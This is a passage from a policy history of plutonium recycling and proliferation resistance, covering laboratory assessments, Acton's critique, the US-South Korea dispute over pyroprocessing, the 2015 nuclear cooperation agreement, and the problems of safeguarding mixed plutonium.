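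The developers' point about theft was stronger. Uranium makes the product bulkier, so thieves would have to take more of it. NUEX was designed for one to three parts of uranium to each part of plutonium, so a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) would come in 16 to 32 kg of mixed metal, not counting the oxygen in the oxide. The extra weight would make it harder for thieves to leave a guarded building, and the six laboratories had also credited dilution with some value against theft. It is still a small obstacle compared with having to steal a spent fuel assembly.

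Hesketh and colleagues called plutonium-238 a particularly effective barrier because it gives off a great deal of heat and cannot be chemically separated from other plutonium isotopes. It forms when a reactor burns fuel containing neptunium. But Bathke and colleagues calculated that plutonium-238 would have to make up 80 per cent of the plutonium for the material to fall into the low band. Its share in ordinary spent fuel is no more than about 8 per cent, and they knew of no sustainable source of enough plutonium-238 to reach 80 per cent.

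They tested one further pass through a reactor, using recycled plutonium without added neptunium. The score fell from 2.49 to 2.23 for plutonium from lightly used fuel, and from 1.99 to 1.87 for plutonium from heavily used fuel. Adding neptunium would lower these scores somewhat more, but they are still far above the low band.

Some supporters of recycling held that plutonium from power reactors was a poor weapons material to begin with. Hesketh and colleagues called it "far from ideal" but accepted that someone could use it in an inefficient device. Bathke and colleagues traced the belief that it was unattractive to the special case of a technically limited state that insisted on a reliably large explosion. They had a second version of their score for that case, and reactor plutonium fell into its low band. They advised against using this version to plan safeguards or security, because terrorists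 would accept any nuclear explosion and more capable states would not face the same limits.

These studies are consistent with a more modest claim, that switching to a mixed product would make theft somewhat harder in a country such as France or Japan that already separates pure plutonium. The 2008 analysts thought the switch could also increase confidence that the country's programme was civilian.

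### Acton and the politics of resistance

James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought that even a sound technical study could miss the main danger. Acton (2009) argued in *The Myth of Proliferation-Resistant Technology* that governments were looking for a technical solution to a political problem. He did not object to technology that made diversion harder or easier to detect, but he worried that governments might spread it without asking how its owners could legally use it.

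Acton's example was DUPIC. The 2008 analysts had rated it well, and Acton agreed that it had advantages in isolation. Operators grind up the spent fuel mechanically instead of dissolving it, so the plant is considerably harder to convert to military use than an ordinary reprocessing plant. Using the recycled fuel in a heavy-water reactor would also leave plutonium that is less attractive for weapons than the plutonium from natural uranium. But Canada, the only commercial supplier of heavy-water reactors, hoped that DUPIC would help it sell more of them, and specialists generally consider these reactors easier to misuse than light-water reactors. A buyer would be unlikely to promise to use only DUPIC fuel. It could legally switch to natural uranium at any time and say that the change saved money or that the DUPIC plant needed repairs. A fuel cycle with a good technical rating could therefore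 give more countries a better route to a bomb.

This example shows that the spread of a technology can reverse the benefit measured at a single plant. It does not show how likely such a reversal is, because the example depends on DUPIC winning new customers for Canadian reactors. The 2008 analysts had partly recognised the problem, noting that heavy-water reactors carried a higher risk of misuse. Acton credited them with considering policy as well as technology, and in this respect rated their work above that of the IAEA and Areva.

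Acton was less impressed by their political assumptions. They had argued that recycling would reduce demand for enriched uranium and so discourage new countries from entering the enrichment business. Acton replied that the cost of developing centrifuges already deterred anyone hoping to make money, and that the governments whose programmes caused concern had not started them for profit. Pakistan and Iraq had wanted weapons, and prestige had sustained Brazil's programme. He also doubted that cleaner waste would persuade the public to accept foreign spent fuel. People objected to living in a "nuclear dump", believed that each country should deal with its own waste, or distrusted their regulators, and advanced reprocessing would not change these views.

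Other countries might follow the American example without copying the American technology. PUREX was simpler, well documented and legal, so a country new to reprocessing might prefer it to UREX+. Japan had spent about $20 billion on its slightly modified PUREX plant at Rokkasho and expected to run it until at least 2045. Acton thought Japan was unlikely to switch. This weakens the modest defence of mixed products, because the countries with the most to gain from switching had already paid for another technology.

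The choice of method could also affect the result. Areva used its own scoring system, based on the opinions of an expert panel, and found that fuel cycles with and without reprocessing had comparable proliferation resistance. The forum's more systematic method led to the opposite conclusion. Acton wanted governments to agree on one transparent method and to have political scientists and engineers work together on assessments.

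### What policymakers did with the assessments

The department's nuclear energy office and the National Nuclear Security Administration later asked the National Academy of Sciences how useful such assessments were. Its committee reported in 2013 that technical work contributed to decisions on exports, inspection, research and nuclear cooperation with other countries. But officials seldom used methods like the forum's, in which experts score a fuel cycle against a fixed list of attributes. They usually asked a team of specialists to study a particular technology in a particular country, often with help from the intelligence agencies. Some also worked from short checklists, such as the nine requirements that every proposed nuclear cooperation agreement had to satisfy.

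Officials told the committee that the scoring methods had not revealed any proliferation problem they did not already know about. Some distrusted a single score for a complicated question, or feared that it would constrain their decisions. The committee also found that analysts had often gathered expert opinions poorly or failed to document how they did it, and that they had not tested how far the results depended on their assumptions. Turning opinions into scores could also make an assessment look more objective than it was. These criticisms apply to the method used by Bari and colleagues, and they are a good reason not to give much weight to its ranking of groups W, X and Y. They weaken less the finding that the groups hardly differ when the adversary is a state, because Bathke and colleagues and the 2008 analysts supported it with other methods.

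The National Academy of Sciences committee found only a few cases of scoring methods being used to guide research on future reactors and fuel cycles, including earlier work by Bari. It could not tell whether any of this work had influenced a decision, because no decision-maker had cited it directly. The committee still saw some value in the methods, because they could show where inspectors would be most effective and gave specialists from different countries a common vocabulary. It advised against a new or larger programme to develop them further.

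For decisions about research, the committee recommended asking a few broad questions early and revisiting them as a design became more detailed. It wanted officials to compare each proposed fuel cycle with the once-through cycle already used in the United States, a comparison that the 2008 analysts had made but Bari and colleagues had not.

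## South Korea's request to pyroprocess and the 2015 agreement

South Korea was asking Washington for permission to produce mixed plutonium while American laboratories were finding that such material offered little extra protection against a state that owns the plant. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government laboratory, had been developing pyroprocessing since 1997, for much of that time with American help. By 2008 it wanted to experiment on real spent fuel in South Korea and had plans for larger plants. The experiments required US consent, and Washington had several reasons to hesitate.

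### Why Washington was wary

US law requires a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, for significant nuclear trade with another country. The United States and South Korea first signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1956, according to the preamble of their 1974 *Agreement for Cooperation*, which was still in force when the dispute began. The 1974 agreement required US consent before South Korean spent fuel containing American material could be "altered in form or content", a clause quoted in von Hippel's *South Korean Reprocessing* (2010). The wording covers much more than reprocessing. South Korean officials also made a policy of asking for consent even when the material was not American.

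In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee's government was pursuing nuclear weapons, an effort it had begun after President Nixon proposed that America's Asian allies take the main responsibility for their own defence. France agreed in 1975 to sell South Korea a pilot reprocessing plant, but US pressure ended the negotiations the following year. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 and gave up the weapons effort later in the decade, again under US pressure.

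In 1992 North and South Korea jointly declared that they would "not possess nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities". This went further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows both. North Korea broke the declaration, but the South continued to observe it in the hope that the North would eventually return to it.

In 2004 Seoul admitted that its scientists had experimented with separating plutonium from spent fuel two decades earlier. The government then publicly committed to peaceful use and transparency, and in June 2008 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. The experiments made it harder for Seoul to argue that its record alone should decide whether it could pyroprocess, though they did not show that South Korea still wanted a bomb.

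### Seoul's case

South Korea's most urgent argument concerned the storage of spent fuel. The country had 10,083 tonnes of it at the end of 2008 and was adding 700 tonnes a year, according to a presentation from Harvard's Belfer Center. The nuclear utility expected the pools at its Kori site to fill up in 2016 and those at its other three sites by 2021. Communities near the reactors were expected to resist extra storage. In 2009 the government began a public consultation on the problem, but the president's office halted it six months later.

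KAERI offered pyroprocessing as a way to remove spent fuel from reactor sites and, with fast reactors, to generate more electricity from it in a country that imports almost all its energy. In *An Analysis of Constraints on Pyroprocessing Technology Development in ROK*, Ryu (2023) gives the institute's estimate that pyroprocessing and fast reactors could cut the area of a repository to one sixty-eighth of that needed for direct disposal. Ryu, who works at KAERI, says the estimate rests on theoretical calculations.

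South Koreans also wanted the same treatment as Japan. In an agreement that took effect in 1988, the United States gave Japan advance consent, which covered a whole programme instead of a single request. Japan could separate pure plutonium and enrich uranium to just under 20 per cent, even in plants it had not yet built. The European Union and Switzerland had advance consent to reprocess, and India had it on certain conditions. South Korea had one of the world's largest nuclear industries and had won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates, but it still needed US permission case by case.

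Pyroprocessing seemed to offer a way of meeting these aims without breaking the 1992 declaration, provided that it did not count as reprocessing.

### The argument over a definition

Ryu argues that pyroprocessing does not count as reprocessing. All the transuranics deposit on KAERI's liquid cadmium electrode at nearly the same voltage, so operators cannot collect the plutonium by itself. Ryu adds that every commercial reprocessing plant uses PUREX, and that no country has made weapons with plutonium from pyroprocessing. Ryu would therefore class pyroprocessing as an "alteration in form or content", along with work such as laboratory examination of spent fuel rods.

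Ryu quotes three definitions of reprocessing, and two of them cover pyroprocessing. The IAEA's glossary describes a reprocessing plant as one that dissolves spent fuel and then chemically separates nuclear material from fission products. The Congressional Research Service defines reprocessing as chemically separating uranium and plutonium from irradiated fuel. Neither definition requires the plutonium to be pure, and a pyroprocessing plant removes most of the fission products. Only the Nuclear Suppliers Group's definition supports Ryu, because it refers to separating plutonium and uranium from "other transuranic elements" as well as from fission products. Ryu's historical argument is also weak, since nobody has run a commercial pyroprocessing plant that a government could have misused.

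South Korea would still have needed US consent if pyroprocessing had not been classed as reprocessing, because the 1974 agreement required consent for the category Ryu preferred. The classification mattered because a reprocessing plant would violate the 1992 declaration, and US rules barred American help for reprocessing abroad.

### How the American position changed

For several years Washington made much the same argument as Seoul. In 2002 the Bush administration approved joint research and ruled that pyroprocessing was not reprocessing, largely because it did not separate pure plutonium. It continued the cooperation in 2006. The U.S. State Department's *U.S.-ROK Pyroprocessing Cooperation* (2008), a confidential cable that later leaked, gives the history of both decisions. The US-Korea Institute (2011) noted that scientists at an American government laboratory had developed the technology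 and that the United States had shared it freely.

South Korean scientists could join experiments on irradiated fuel at US laboratories but could not carry them out at home. Still, according to Ryu, US officials promised at a closed meeting in April 2006 to help develop pyroprocessing. Seoul took this to mean that the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership would treat South Korea as a supplier of fuel services, not merely a customer, and joined in December 2007.

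The following month a US official told a reporter, "Pyroprocessing is not reprocessing because it does not produce pure plutonium." The Arms Control Association's *Concerns Raised as South Korea Joins GNEP* reports this remark and another official's warning that some colleagues were "wringing their hands" over the question. A third official treated Seoul's signature on the partnership's principles as a significant guarantee that South Korea would not separate pure plutonium. The US government had supplied both the claim of proliferation resistance and the legal conclusion that South Korean officials drew from it.

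The first public sign of a reversal came in May 2008, when Carter Savage, who directed fuel cycle research at the Department of Energy, said at the Carnegie Endowment that pyroprocessing was "obviously" reprocessing if a plant carried out every step. The Arms Control Association's *S. Korean Pyroprocessing Awaits U.S. Decision* later described his remark as a rare public statement on a question that had divided the government.

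On 20 October 2008 Mary Alice Hayward, a deputy assistant secretary of state, told South Korean officials that Washington now considered the full process to be reprocessing. According to the cable, this was mainly because newer methods left far fewer fission products in the plutonium and because KAERI had moved from treating spent fuel as waste to planning a complete fuel cycle with fast reactors. US officials were also worried about the talks on North Korea's weapons and about their campaign to restrict exports of reprocessing technology.

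Hayward did not end the cooperation. She offered to share sensitive technology if South Korea accepted a package of limits, including these:

- South Korea would shelve plans for further plants to treat spent fuel, at least until both governments had judged the technology feasible and acceptable.
- Work on spent fuel from the electrorefining stage onwards would take place in the United States or an agreed third country.
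- Any future plant able to do more than the first stage, electroreduction, would preferably be outside South Korea.
- Joint research on electrorefining would stick to methods that gave "a relatively impure plutonium-bearing product", unless both sides decided otherwise.

The last condition shows that US officials still saw some value in an impure product, but they no longer thought the impurity was enough to make a plant in South Korea acceptable.

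KAERI's immediate priority was to start electroreduction, which turns oxide fuel into metal, on real spent fuel at a small facility it had already built. An adviser to the US delegation reported that KAERI staff came away thinking the United States had agreed to this, when it had only offered to begin the process of deciding whether to allow it.

In December 2008 Seoul adopted a long-term plan that included demonstrating the whole system at home. The cable shows that the Bush administration had conveyed the American reversal two months earlier, although Ryu attributes it to the Obama administration and says that it embarrassed South Korea, which had only just committed itself. By then the institute had spent more than ten years on the technology, and about a tenth of its 1,100 employees worked on it.

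At a Carnegie conference on 29 March 2011, Richard Stratford, the State Department official responsible for nuclear cooperation agreements, said in answer to a question that the Department of Energy "states, frankly and positively, that pyroprocessing is reprocessing. Period. Full-stop." (transcribed in Lewis, 2011, *Pyroprocessing is Reprocessing*). Horner's *Pyroprocessing Is Reprocessing* reported that this appeared to be the US government's strongest public statement on the subject.

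Stratford said that when the cooperation started, "the product was not weapons-usable", but that combining electroreduction with electrorefining had since made it dangerous. His explanation is entirely technical, whereas the 2008 cable also attributes the change to South Korea's ambitions and US export policy. Kang and von Hippel had published their doubts about the radiation barrier in 2005, well before officials changed their classification.

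### Storage without pyroprocessing

The strongest reply to the storage argument was that pyroprocessing would come too late and treat too little fuel. KAERI planned a plant to treat 10 tonnes of spent fuel a year by 2016, when the country's pressurised light-water reactors would be discharging more than 400 tonnes a year. A larger plant, planned for 2025, would treat 100 tonnes a year, but von Hippel expected annual discharges to reach 800 tonnes by 2030. Seven-eighths of the newly discharged fuel would still need storage, as would all the spent fuel already in the pools.

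The fast reactors meant to use the product were even further off, and KAERI proposed only one before 2050, a 0.6-gigawatt demonstration reactor. Von Hippel calculated that South Korea would need 16 to 30 gigawatts of fast reactors to burn the transuranics from its planned fleet of ordinary reactors. The 2025 plant would recover about a tonne of transuranics a year. The demonstration reactor would need a starting stock of 2 to 3 tonnes of plutonium but would then consume only 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes a year, so the rest would accumulate. Even the 10-tonne plant would recover about 100 kg of plutonium a year, or roughly twelve significant quantities.

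The alternative was to move older fuel from the pools into dry casks, large sealed containers cooled by air. South Korea already used dry storage at its Wolsong site. Von Hippel cited a storage cost of about $100 per kilogram, from a study funded by Areva. He compared this with an extra $2,400 per kilogram for PUREX reprocessing in Japan. At those prices, 800 tonnes of fuel would cost $80 million to store and $1.9 billion to reprocess. A comparison by a US laboratory suggested that pyroprocessing could cost considerably more than PUREX. South Korea's utility declined to back KAERI's plan until it saw credible figures.

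In *Dealing With South Korea's Spent Fuel Challenges Without Pyroprocessing* (2013), Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper argued that the country could store its fuel this way for at least sixty years while it looked for a permanent site. The utility had already gained some time by packing fuel more tightly in its pools and moving fuel to newer reactors, and people now spoke of 2024 as the deadline.

Cask storage still faced local opposition because neighbours feared it would become permanent. Local politics could block even the transfer of fuel from Kori to the neighbouring Shin-Kori reactors, which were in another jurisdiction. Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper proposed assuring communities that the fuel would leave when the reactors closed, and that a town accepting a central store would not also have to host the final repository. Von Hippel recommended offering money, as a package that included $300 million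 had helped persuade communities around Wolsong to accept a repository for less radioactive waste. These measures might have failed, but a pyroprocessing plant would also have needed a community willing to receive spent fuel from the whole country.

KAERI had a better argument about the long term, because South Korea is small and crowded. Von Hippel thought KAERI had exaggerated the saving in repository space by using calculations for Yucca Mountain, where capacity depended on the heat released over many centuries. KAERI's design would bury copper canisters in wet granite, surrounded by clay that must not dry out, so its capacity depended on the fuel's heat at the time of burial. Transuranics supply slightly less than half of that heat in forty-year-old fuel. Removing them would therefore roughly double the repository's capacity, but storing the fuel until it was a hundred years old would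 do the same.

Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper also proposed research on boreholes several kilometres deep. Workers would put intact spent fuel at the bottom and seal at least the top three kilometres. Under some scenarios, the boreholes would need one to two times the surface area of the smaller repository KAERI hoped for, but without any chemical separation. However, boreholes were expensive and untested, and the fuel would be hard to retrieve.

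### North Korea and precedent

South Korea did not need pyroprocessing soon because it could store its spent fuel, but that does not explain why Washington opposed the technology so firmly. Robert Einhorn, who had been the chief US negotiator, gave the fullest public account of the US reasons in Seoul in October 2013. He explained in *U.S.-ROK Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* that the United States considered pyroprocessing only slightly more proliferation-resistant than ordinary reprocessing, much as the laboratories had found in 2009.

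He said he accepted South Korea's assurances about its intentions, and that the difficulty was the example advance consent would set. Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Vietnam were waiting to negotiate their own agreements and would notice if Seoul won it. Japan was then the only country without nuclear weapons that was reprocessing or trying to, so South Korea would have been the second. North Korea would also be harder to persuade to give up its plants if it could point to similar ones in the South.

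Some officials in Washington had feared in 2008 that the pyroprocessing programme would make it easier for Seoul to build weapons, and Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper reported the same worry after North Korea's nuclear test of February 2013. The argument based on North Korea had an obvious weakness, which South Korean advocates pointed out. The North had ignored the 1992 declaration for years while the South kept to it, and there was little sign that further restraint would change this. The argument based on precedent was stronger because it did not depend on Pyongyang's good faith.

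### The talks, 2010–2015

In March 2010 Prime Minister Chung Un-chan told a conference in Seoul that South Korea planned to develop a complete fuel cycle. The Korea Times' *Pyroprocessing Method* (2010) reported this under a heading that called the plan reprocessing, a term officials disputed. Formal talks on replacing the 1974 agreement opened on 25 October 2010. The two governments also agreed to a ten-year joint study of pyroprocessing and other options. This let them postpone the technical question, but they still had to deal with the political one.

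*Beyond the Politics of the U.S.–South Korea 123 Agreement* (Kim 2014) describes how the talks became a test of the alliance. Before they began, Seoul asked Washington to appoint a senior political figure who knew South Korea, instead of the usual State Department specialist. Washington appointed someone senior, but whose expertise was still in nonproliferation. President Lee Myung-bak had made energy independence a national goal, and his officials linked it to enrichment and reprocessing. Some of them saw enrichment as the better business, and Seoul soon demanded it alongside pyroprocessing.

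Park Geun-hye, Park Chung-hee's daughter, became president in February 2013 and raised the subject with one American visitor after another. She set three goals: managing spent fuel, securing a reliable supply of enriched uranium, and making South Korean reactors more competitive abroad. Kim observes that South Koreans heard this as a request for pyroprocessing and enrichment, while Americans took the goals literally and thought Seoul could meet all three without either technology.

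Einhorn's speech reflected the American interpretation. He said South Korea bought enriched uranium from several countries without trouble and could buy a share in a foreign enrichment plant for extra security. Japan had spent billions of dollars on its own enrichment technology and, by one estimate, produced fuel at two and a half times the world price. South Korea had also won the Emirates contract without being able to offer domestically produced fuel.

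In April 2013, the governments decided to extend the old agreement, which was due to expire in March 2014, for two years. *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Nikitin and Holt, 2015) dates the formal extension to March 2014. Kim thinks Einhorn's visit helped prepare opinion in Seoul for a compromise by making the American position widely known there for the first time.

Negotiators agreed on a text on 22 April 2015. It did not give South Korea the permission it had sought, but *S. Korea, US strike new civil nuclear deal* (2015) reported that Seoul welcomed it as a framework for managing spent fuel and increasing exports. The governments signed it on 15 June, and *S. Korea, US ratify new civilian nuclear pact* (2015) reported that it took effect on 25 November.

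### What the 2015 agreement allows

The agreement lasts twenty years, with one automatic five-year extension. In October 2015, the State Department's Thomas Countryman told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States kept its right to refuse consent for the storage, transfer, enrichment or reprocessing of material covered by the agreement (Countryman, 2015, *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Thomas M. Countryman on the President’s Submission*). South Korea received advance consent for some activities and a procedure for seeking consent for others.

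| Activity | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|
| Laboratory examination of spent fuel at listed facilities | Allowed |
| Preparing spent fuel and electroreduction at existing research facilities | Allowed by advance consent |
| Sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing | Allowed |
| Electrorefining and later stages of pyroprocessing in South Korea | Needs further US consent |
| Enriching uranium in South Korea | Needs further US consent |

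The division between electroreduction and the later stages follows the one US officials drew in 2008. Electroreduction does not separate plutonium from uranium or the other transuranics. It does carry some risk, because, as von Hippel points out, the heat drives off caesium-137, the source of most of the penetrating radiation from older spent fuel. But a state would still have to carry out the main chemical separation.

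Shortly before the agreement's text was final, Kim and Hibbs (2015), in *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means*, expected that South Korea could send spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing but would need US consent to bring the plutonium back as mixed-oxide fuel. Such an arrangement would let South Korea get rid of some spent fuel without acquiring a reprocessing plant or an unsupervised stock of plutonium.

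For the activities that still need consent, the agreement created a High-Level Bilateral Commission. The US deputy energy secretary and a South Korean vice foreign minister lead it, and it has four working groups, on spent fuel, fuel supply, nuclear security, and exports and export controls. The route to advance consent runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials from both countries use the commission to assess whether a proposed method is technically feasible, economically viable, open to effective safeguards and acceptable on nonproliferation grounds. The joint study supplies evidence on pyroprocessing.
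2. If the results are satisfactory, the two governments must agree in writing.
3. The US energy secretary has the final say on whether consent would significantly increase the risk of proliferation.

South Korea can therefore have its request considered without renegotiating the whole agreement, but the United States does not have to approve anything by a particular date.

*Reviewing the Civil Nuclear Agreement in South Korea* (2019), the transcript of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing, shows that senators disagreed about how much the United States had conceded. Bob Corker, the Republican chairman, objected that the agreement allowed the first step of pyroprocessing and provided for enrichment up to 20 per cent, which he thought sent mixed signals to countries such as Saudi Arabia. Ben Cardin, the senior Democrat, called it a fair compromise because the energy secretary would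 decide on pyroprocessing only after the study.

Corker's description of enrichment was exaggerated. The Arms Control Association's *S. Korea, U.S. Sign Civil Nuclear Pact* (2015) reported, consistent with Countryman's account, that the advance consent covered relatively uncontroversial work but not enrichment or pyroprocessing. Corker's point about precedent was stronger, because the Emirates and Taiwan had accepted a legal ban on both technologies and South Korea had not.

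The 1974 agreement had put obligations only on South Korea, but the 2015 agreement also raised the country's status by giving it some rights of consent over American activities. Writing in Seoul, Park (2025) called this a "paradigm shift" in *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* and counted the recognition of pyroprocessing research among the gains.

### How much the resistance claim contributed

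The claim that pyroprocessing was proliferation-resistant did much to start the dispute. It gave KAERI reason to think Washington would accept its programme, and Seoul a way to seek a fuel cycle without openly abandoning the 1992 declaration. Because US officials had endorsed the claim in 2002 and 2006, Seoul saw their reversal as a broken promise as well as a refusal. If they had called the full process reprocessing from the beginning, South Korea might still have wanted it but would have had less reason to expect approval.

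The claim that pyroprocessing is proliferation-resistant does not explain why the talks were so hard to finish. South Korea also pressed for enrichment, which nobody argued was proliferation-resistant. American consent did not depend on what stayed mixed with the plutonium either, since Japan had permission to use PUREX, which the United States regarded as slightly more dangerous than pyroprocessing. Washington defended the difference in treatment mainly by saying that Japan already had a working plant when it received consent. This was a coherent policy for limiting the number of countries with such plants, but to South Koreans it looked like a reward for having started earlier.

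After North Korea's nuclear test in May 2009, opposition politicians in Seoul began to demand "nuclear sovereignty", meaning the same rights as Japan. Washington's willingness to let Iran keep some enrichment made the comparison more painful. According to Kim, some advocates would have been satisfied if the United States had acknowledged South Korea's right to enrich and pyroprocess while trusting it not to use that right. Measuring the plutonium mixture more accurately would not have met this demand.

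If pyroprocessing had made plutonium useless to the state that owned the plant, Washington could have approved it without setting a dangerous precedent and could much more easily have granted South Korea parity with Japan. But the laboratories found that the advantage was small, so the two governments had to bargain over trust and status.

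## The joint US–Korean study and the problem of inspection, 2011–2021

In 2011, while negotiators argued over consent, the two governments gave the technical questions to their laboratories in the ten-year Joint Fuel Cycle Study.

Von Hippel reports that Washington first made a smaller commitment, in January 2010, to what Vice Foreign Minister Chun Yung-woo described as an expert feasibility study of pyroprocessing, to take place before the talks on a new nuclear cooperation agreement. Instead, the study ran alongside the talks and long outlasted them. The US-Korea Institute saw the American offer as a sign of some open-mindedness. The study also let both governments put off a decision. KAERI could keep working on pyroprocessing and Seoul could keep asking for permission, while Washington neither approved the technology nor refused an ally outright. Petersson-Ivre (2022), in *Revisiting Reprocessing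 in South Korea*, writes that the Obama administration agreed to "kick the problem down the road". According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights*, the 2015 agreement then made the study one of its "pathways" to a later decision on consent.

### What the laboratories did

KAERI, Argonne and Idaho National Laboratory carried out the research, so the laboratories that had developed pyroprocessing also evaluated it. A steering committee of officials oversaw them. Kim Bong-su's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* lists its members as the US State Department, the Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, and South Korea's science ministry, foreign ministry and Nuclear Safety and Security Commission.

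The two governments wanted to know whether pyroprocessing was technically feasible, whether it made economic sense and whether inspectors could safeguard it. They had also agreed to study other ways of dealing with spent fuel. But in 2013 Dalnoki-Veress and Pomper reported that South Korea was willing to support work only on pyroprocessing, and that even this work had almost stopped during the dispute over the new agreement. Both writers wanted the study to include very long storage, deep boreholes and facilities shared between countries. A study confined to pyroprocessing could show whether the technology worked, but not whether South Korea would do better to leave its fuel in casks.

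The main experiment took place in Idaho, where Korean scientists could work with real spent fuel without Washington having to approve a plant in South Korea. Idaho National Laboratory planned an "Integrated Recycle Test" that would copy the Korean process as closely as possible, using fuel from a commercial pressurised-water reactor. According to *Engineering Scale Pyroprocessing Activities in the United States* (Fredrickson and Yoo, 2023), a report for the US nuclear regulator, the laboratory had to use the oxide fuel it could get, including mixed-oxide fuel from the Fast Flux Test Facility and some fuel from two old light-water reactors, one in Belgium and one in Illinois. It processed about 26 kg in nine runs. Staff made the recovered plutonium mixture into small samples of metal fuel, irradiated them in Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor and then examined them.

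This went further than Idaho's earlier work on metal fuel from EBR-II, because it included the conversion of oxide to metal and ended with new fuel. But the runs averaged just under 3 kg, and the 10-tonne-a-year plant that KAERI had hoped to open by 2016 would have treated all 26 kg in about a day. Such small batches could show that the chemistry worked, but not how measurement errors would build up in a plant handling hundreds of kilograms of plutonium.

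### A thousand pages and no published conclusion

On 1 September 2021 South Korea's science ministry said the steering committee had approved the laboratories' report on their ten-year study. KED Global's *US, Korea approve nuclear fuel recycle technology* (2021) describes the report as about a thousand pages long. The two governments agreed not to release the details, so the public has had to rely on competing descriptions.

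KED Global's coverage was the most enthusiastic. It said the team had secured the world's first technology of its kind, able to process 4 to 5 kg of fuel at a time, and that the report found the work ready for follow-up research towards commercial use. It also said the ministry would draw up a commercialisation plan within the year. The ministry denied this. According to Kim Bong-su, the ministry said the report recorded the research, reached no conclusion on feasibility and proposed more work.

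At the end of the month, Kim Bong-su wrote in *10 Years of Research and Reexamination?* that, according to the ministry, the American side still had proliferation concerns. He also wrote that the report contained no review of sodium-cooled fast reactors, although his earlier article had listed them among the report's subjects. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the report.

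The debate in Seoul was about money as well as non-proliferation. South Korea spent about 670 billion won on pyroprocessing and fast reactors between 1997 and 2017. In 2017, members of the National Assembly questioned whether the technology was feasible, and the assembly agreed to wait for the joint study before deciding on further research. After the study, supporters said it had confirmed that pyroprocessing was feasible. Opponents said the technology was unproven and that another 600 billion won would mainly keep its researchers employed. The ministry appointed a committee to review the case, and seven of its nine members had taken part in the previous review. Aju Daily's report on the committee repeated the claim that the product was far too hot and radioactive to use in a weapon, which US laboratories had contradicted twelve years earlier.

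The harshest assessment came from von Hippel and Kang, who had calculated the radiation from mixed plutonium in 2005 and had seen leaked pages of the report. In *Why joint US-South Korean research on plutonium separation raises nuclear proliferation danger* (2022), they said the report showed "deliberate blindness" to the economic and proliferation problems and ignored decades of failed attempts to commercialise such technology. They suspected the laboratories of prolonging the collaboration until new governments in both countries would let KAERI build a prototype plant and a fast reactor. They wrote that Seoul had accepted the report as grounds for continuing the research and that the Biden administration was not seeking an independent review.

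Washington's position was that the governments needed "at least three or four more years" before drawing conclusions on feasibility or proliferation, according to a senior US official quoted in the article reprinted in Law in Action's *The Secret Nuclear Weapons Capabilities of States*. In December 2023, Fredrickson and Yoo still described the study as continuing.

Little of the study has been published because the Department of Energy treats reprocessing as sensitive technology, and the laboratories worked under an agreement that controlled its transfer to South Korea. Electrorefining was more sensitive than the conversion of oxide to metal. Today's export rules would bar much of what American scientists once published about pyroprocessing equipment. The technology's sensitivity is a good reason to withhold engineering details, but a weaker one to withhold cost estimates or the general findings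 on safeguards. As a compromise, Petersson-Ivre suggested that independent experts review the data without necessarily publishing them, which would require both governments to agree.

### Why mixed plutonium is harder to measure

Research on safeguards has been more open, and some of it counts against keeping plutonium mixed. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argued that IAEA safeguards still rested on verifying that nobody had diverted declared material, despite the new concern about secret plants. A year later he applied this to the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, arguing that its "proliferation-resistant" plants would be harder to inspect than the PUREX plants they were meant to improve on.

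The first difficulty is measuring how much plutonium enters a pyroprocessing plant. Operators of a PUREX plant collect the dissolved fuel in an accountancy tank and use the liquid's volume, density and metal concentrations to calculate how much plutonium it contains. Fredrickson and Yoo say that this measurement is not possible in pyroprocessing, where fuel goes in as chopped metal, pellets or powder. One piece of a fuel rod may not represent the rest, because the ends and the middle receive different numbers of neutrons in the reactor.

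Plant operators have to track plutonium in molten salt, molten metal, casting waste, leftovers in the baskets and deposits stuck to the equipment. A sample of salt is reliable only if the salt is well mixed, and Fredrickson and Yoo list uniformity and sampling among the technology's challenges. An industrial electrorefiner might hold a tonne or more of salt, so a small error in the measured concentration could leave a good deal of plutonium unaccounted for. Some salt also leaves the vessel with the uranium deposits that operators lift out, and at Idaho it makes up about 11 per cent of the deposits' weight.

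The other elements also interfere with the instruments. Inspectors often measure plutonium inside a closed container by counting neutrons, but curium-244 emits so many that they mask those from the plutonium. In the twenty-year-old mixture that Kang and von Hippel modelled in 2005, plutonium made up 82 per cent of the weight but supplied only about 1 per cent of the neutron dose. A PUREX plant sends the curium to waste, so its plutonium product does not have this problem.

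Lyman expected the interference to be worst where plutonium is already hard to measure, in waste and in material stuck inside equipment. Taking samples for the laboratory would also become more dangerous. Operators would have to measure neptunium and americium separately, with less precision than they can achieve for plutonium. In *Proliferation Relevance and Safeguards Implications of Partitioning and Transmutation Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2018), Buhmann and Kirchner found that repeated recycling would require safeguards on curium too.

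Lyman argued that Argonne's plan to ship the UREX+1 product to about fifty reactor sites would add to inspectors' work, because they would have to explain any difference between measurements made before and after shipment.

These objections apply mainly to products that keep americium and curium. Adding only uranium, as in COEX, does not create the same neutron problem. But in their 2009 study, the six laboratories had placed the products containing americium and curium in the two lowest-risk groups, so some of the best-rated products were also among the hardest to measure. Lyman noted that the IAEA accepts that some features intended to increase proliferation resistance are "mutually incompatible".

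### What a 1 per cent error means

KAERI's proposed 100-tonne plant would have received about 1,000 kg of plutonium a year. Nobody has operated a commercial pyroprocessing plant, so nobody has measured the uncertainty in plutonium accounting at one. An uncertainty of 1 per cent would be 10 kg a year, slightly more than one significant quantity.

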